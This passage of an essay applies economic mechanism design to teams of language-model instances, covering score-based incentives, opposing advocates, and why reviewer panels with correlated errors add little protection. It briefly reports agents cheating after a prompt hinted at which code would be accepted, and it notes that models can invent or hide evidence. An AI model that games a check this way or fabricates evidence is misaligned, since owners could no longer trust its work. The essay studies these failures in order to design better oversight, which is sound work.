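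The proof requires that one unit's information reveal nothing about another's, and that the units affect each other only through the head's decisions. The example meets these conditions if the two kinds of evidence are independent and the manager sets the sizes. If the instances set their own sizes, each chapter's loss depends directly on what the other instance does. The owner could then use a share of the total result, if the total can be measured.

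### What a reward does when nobody keeps it

An instance has no bank account and usually stops running when its job ends. But Groves's mathematics does not require money, and he allows the reward to be a "success indicator", or score. A score can affect an instance through training or through the wording of its prompt.

A training reward changes the weights before the instance starts work. Park and colleagues trained teams on the final decision alone, which is a form of profit-sharing. A common score makes it hard to tell which member helped or did harm, so training may need many examples. Groves's scheme might give a clearer signal, because a manager's pay depends on the other managers' reports but not on their decisions.

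Badly chosen scores could create the bias they are meant to remove. Suppose a developer rewards the model for getting estimates approved as an analyst and for finding faults as a reviewer. The same model would learn to pursue a different goal under each prompt. Scores that include each role's effects on the others avoid this, provided they measure what the owner wants.

A prompt can also mention a score, for example by telling the analyst that its result is the total number of errors in both chapters. If nobody uses that score in training, the sentence is only another way to state a goal, and the owner could instead ask for as few errors as possible in the whole report. A change of goal like this was enough to remove the prisoner's dilemma between the two section writers.

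Models respond less predictably to promised rewards. Telling models to maximize their own payoff barely changed their reports in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, but one sentence about which code the system accepted led many of Vaid's agents to cheat. A score narrower than the owner's goal can therefore do harm even if it is only a sentence in a prompt.

### Advocates for opposite sides

An owner may also use conflicting goals deliberately. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a principal might appoint a separate agent to argue for each side instead of asking one agent to investigate both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

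Suppose the warehouse client can expand, shrink or leave the business as it is. There may be evidence for expanding and evidence for shrinking. If the client receives neither or both, the best choice is to change nothing. Each search takes effort, and the principal can base pay only on the final decision.

If each search succeeds 40% of the time, an investigator who receives a bonus for any change has a 40% chance of earning it after searching for evidence on one side. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, because two successful searches cancel each other out. The bonus must be 12.5 times the cost of a search to make the second search worthwhile, and the investigator's expected pay for two searches is then 6 times that cost. If searches succeed at least half the time, no bonus is large enough.

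With two advocates, each receives a bonus only if the decision favors their side. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning, compared with no chance for one who doesn't. A bonus of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is now enough to motivate searching, and the expected total pay is just the cost of the two searches.

An instance may not dislike effort as a person does, but training or a prompt could lead it to stop early. If it treats the adoption of its recommendation as success, it also has a reason not to look for evidence against it. Using a separate advocate for each side could then help. In a true team this would be wasteful, because the firm would pay for two instances to read the same background when one could look for evidence on both sides.

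In the model, agents cannot invent or hide evidence. Language models can do both, so an advocate should have to quote the passage that supports each claim, and something other than the advocate should check it. The advocates also have to keep opposing each other, and the simulated visitors in Liss and colleagues' study sometimes drifted into agreement. This might happen less if neither advocate can read the other's arguments until both have finished searching.

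Beniers and colleagues ask whether advocates should search at the same time or in turn. If one finds evidence early, the other can at best return the decision to the status quo. The principal therefore has to reward the status quo to keep the other searching, and so sometimes pays agents more than enough to compensate for their effort. If the advocates take turns, the principal can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found. This reduces the excess pay but takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

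Saving on pay does not matter for instances that keep no pay. Searching in turn can still save computation when the only choice is whether to build and the client will not build without good evidence. The firm can first look for reasons to build, then search for objections only if it finds some. If the first search succeeds 40% of the time, the firm runs 1.4 searches on average instead of 2.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

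If the instances agree on something the owner does not want, better communication will only make them more consistent. Adding reviewers instead helps only if the reviewers miss different faults.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious fault 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound report 10% of the time. A report goes out only if all three approve it.

| Reviewers' errors | All three miss a fault | At least one objects to a sound report |
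|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Common cause in half of cases, independent in the rest | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Identical | 20% | 10% |

The 10.4% is the average of 20% and 0.8%. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would lower it only to about 10.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 10%. Replacing one of the three with an equally skilled reviewer whose errors were independent of the others' would lower it to 2.4%.

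In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations in which every evaluator has to approve a project with organizations in which one approval is enough. Requiring every approval stops more bad projects but also more good ones. The choice matters only when evaluators sometimes disagree, because reviewers with identical errors would make the same decisions under either rule.

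Wrong objections can be a larger problem than missed errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the models for their reasoning before their verdict improved the reviews most. Adding a reviewer with the power to stop a report may therefore harm the firm more through delays than it helps by preventing mistakes.

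A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If *n* members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes vary as much as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent members. The correlation is 0.5 in the case with a common cause, so three reviewers count as 1.5. However large the panel, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones.

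Repeated runs of one model can produce nearly identical outputs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), each model voted five times on behalf of each voter. Claude cast the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly improve representation of the worst-served group of voters. Different instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different strategies, such as working backwards, to separate attempts at competition mathematics did not improve on ordinary majority voting. Calling one copy a "safety reviewer" and another a "quality reviewer" may likewise leave them with most of the same blind spots.

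Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. On another set of answers from 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

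Shared mistakes also affect reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A stronger reviewer from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

Other measurements show how little a panel can add:

| Source | What the models did | Result |
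|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Nine models classified how pairs of sentences relate | The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine counted as about 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions | Errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three counted as about 1.2 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Fifteen models voted on legal questions | The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5% |

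At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the vote could not identify which one. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Song showed that a mixed panel can still find more than copies of the writer's model do. But the owner should measure this on the firm's own work, because models from different companies can make the same errors.

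These studies mostly measure mistakes on questions with accepted answers, but a panel whose members share an objective can fail even when none of them makes a mistake. If every instance accepts more risk than the owner does, adding reviewers will not stop the panel from sending the draft. The owner has to state the risk limit in every prompt, train the model to respect it, or use a model that already does.

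The owner also needs a check that does not depend on the models' agreement. For a program, the check can be a test run. *RTLReviewBench* recommends settling reviewers' disagreements about hardware by simulation. A warehouse report has no such test, but a person can compare its important figures with the original documents, and the owner can keep deciding a random sample of cases independently.

### Matching the design to the case

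A firm can have several of these problems at once. Supplying missing information first usually makes sense, because it takes relatively little effort and makes any remaining difference in goals easier to see. The table lists the main symptom of each problem and what goes wrong if a firm treats it as another.

| Case | Symptom | Suitable design | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instances share the owner's objective but know different things | Mistakes disappear when an instance has the missing fact or a better rule | Assigned tasks, common definitions, and specialists for rare problems | Bonuses and honesty checks use computation but supply no missing facts. In the warehouse example, leaving out all messages costs 0.53 |
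| Roles give the instances different goals | With the same evidence and task, each role favours its own results | Decision rights suited to the size of the bias, scores that count the whole result, and advocates whose evidence someone can check | Treating the instances as a team means believing exaggerated reports. With full bias, this raises the expected loss from 0.80 to 1.10 if the manager decides, and to 2.00 if the instances decide |
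| The instances agree on an objective the owner rejects | Every role makes the same choice, and the owner would choose differently | The owner's limits in every prompt, a retrained or different model, outside tests, and the owner's own decisions on a sample | More copies add confidence but little protection. Three reviewers with identical errors still miss 20% of faults |
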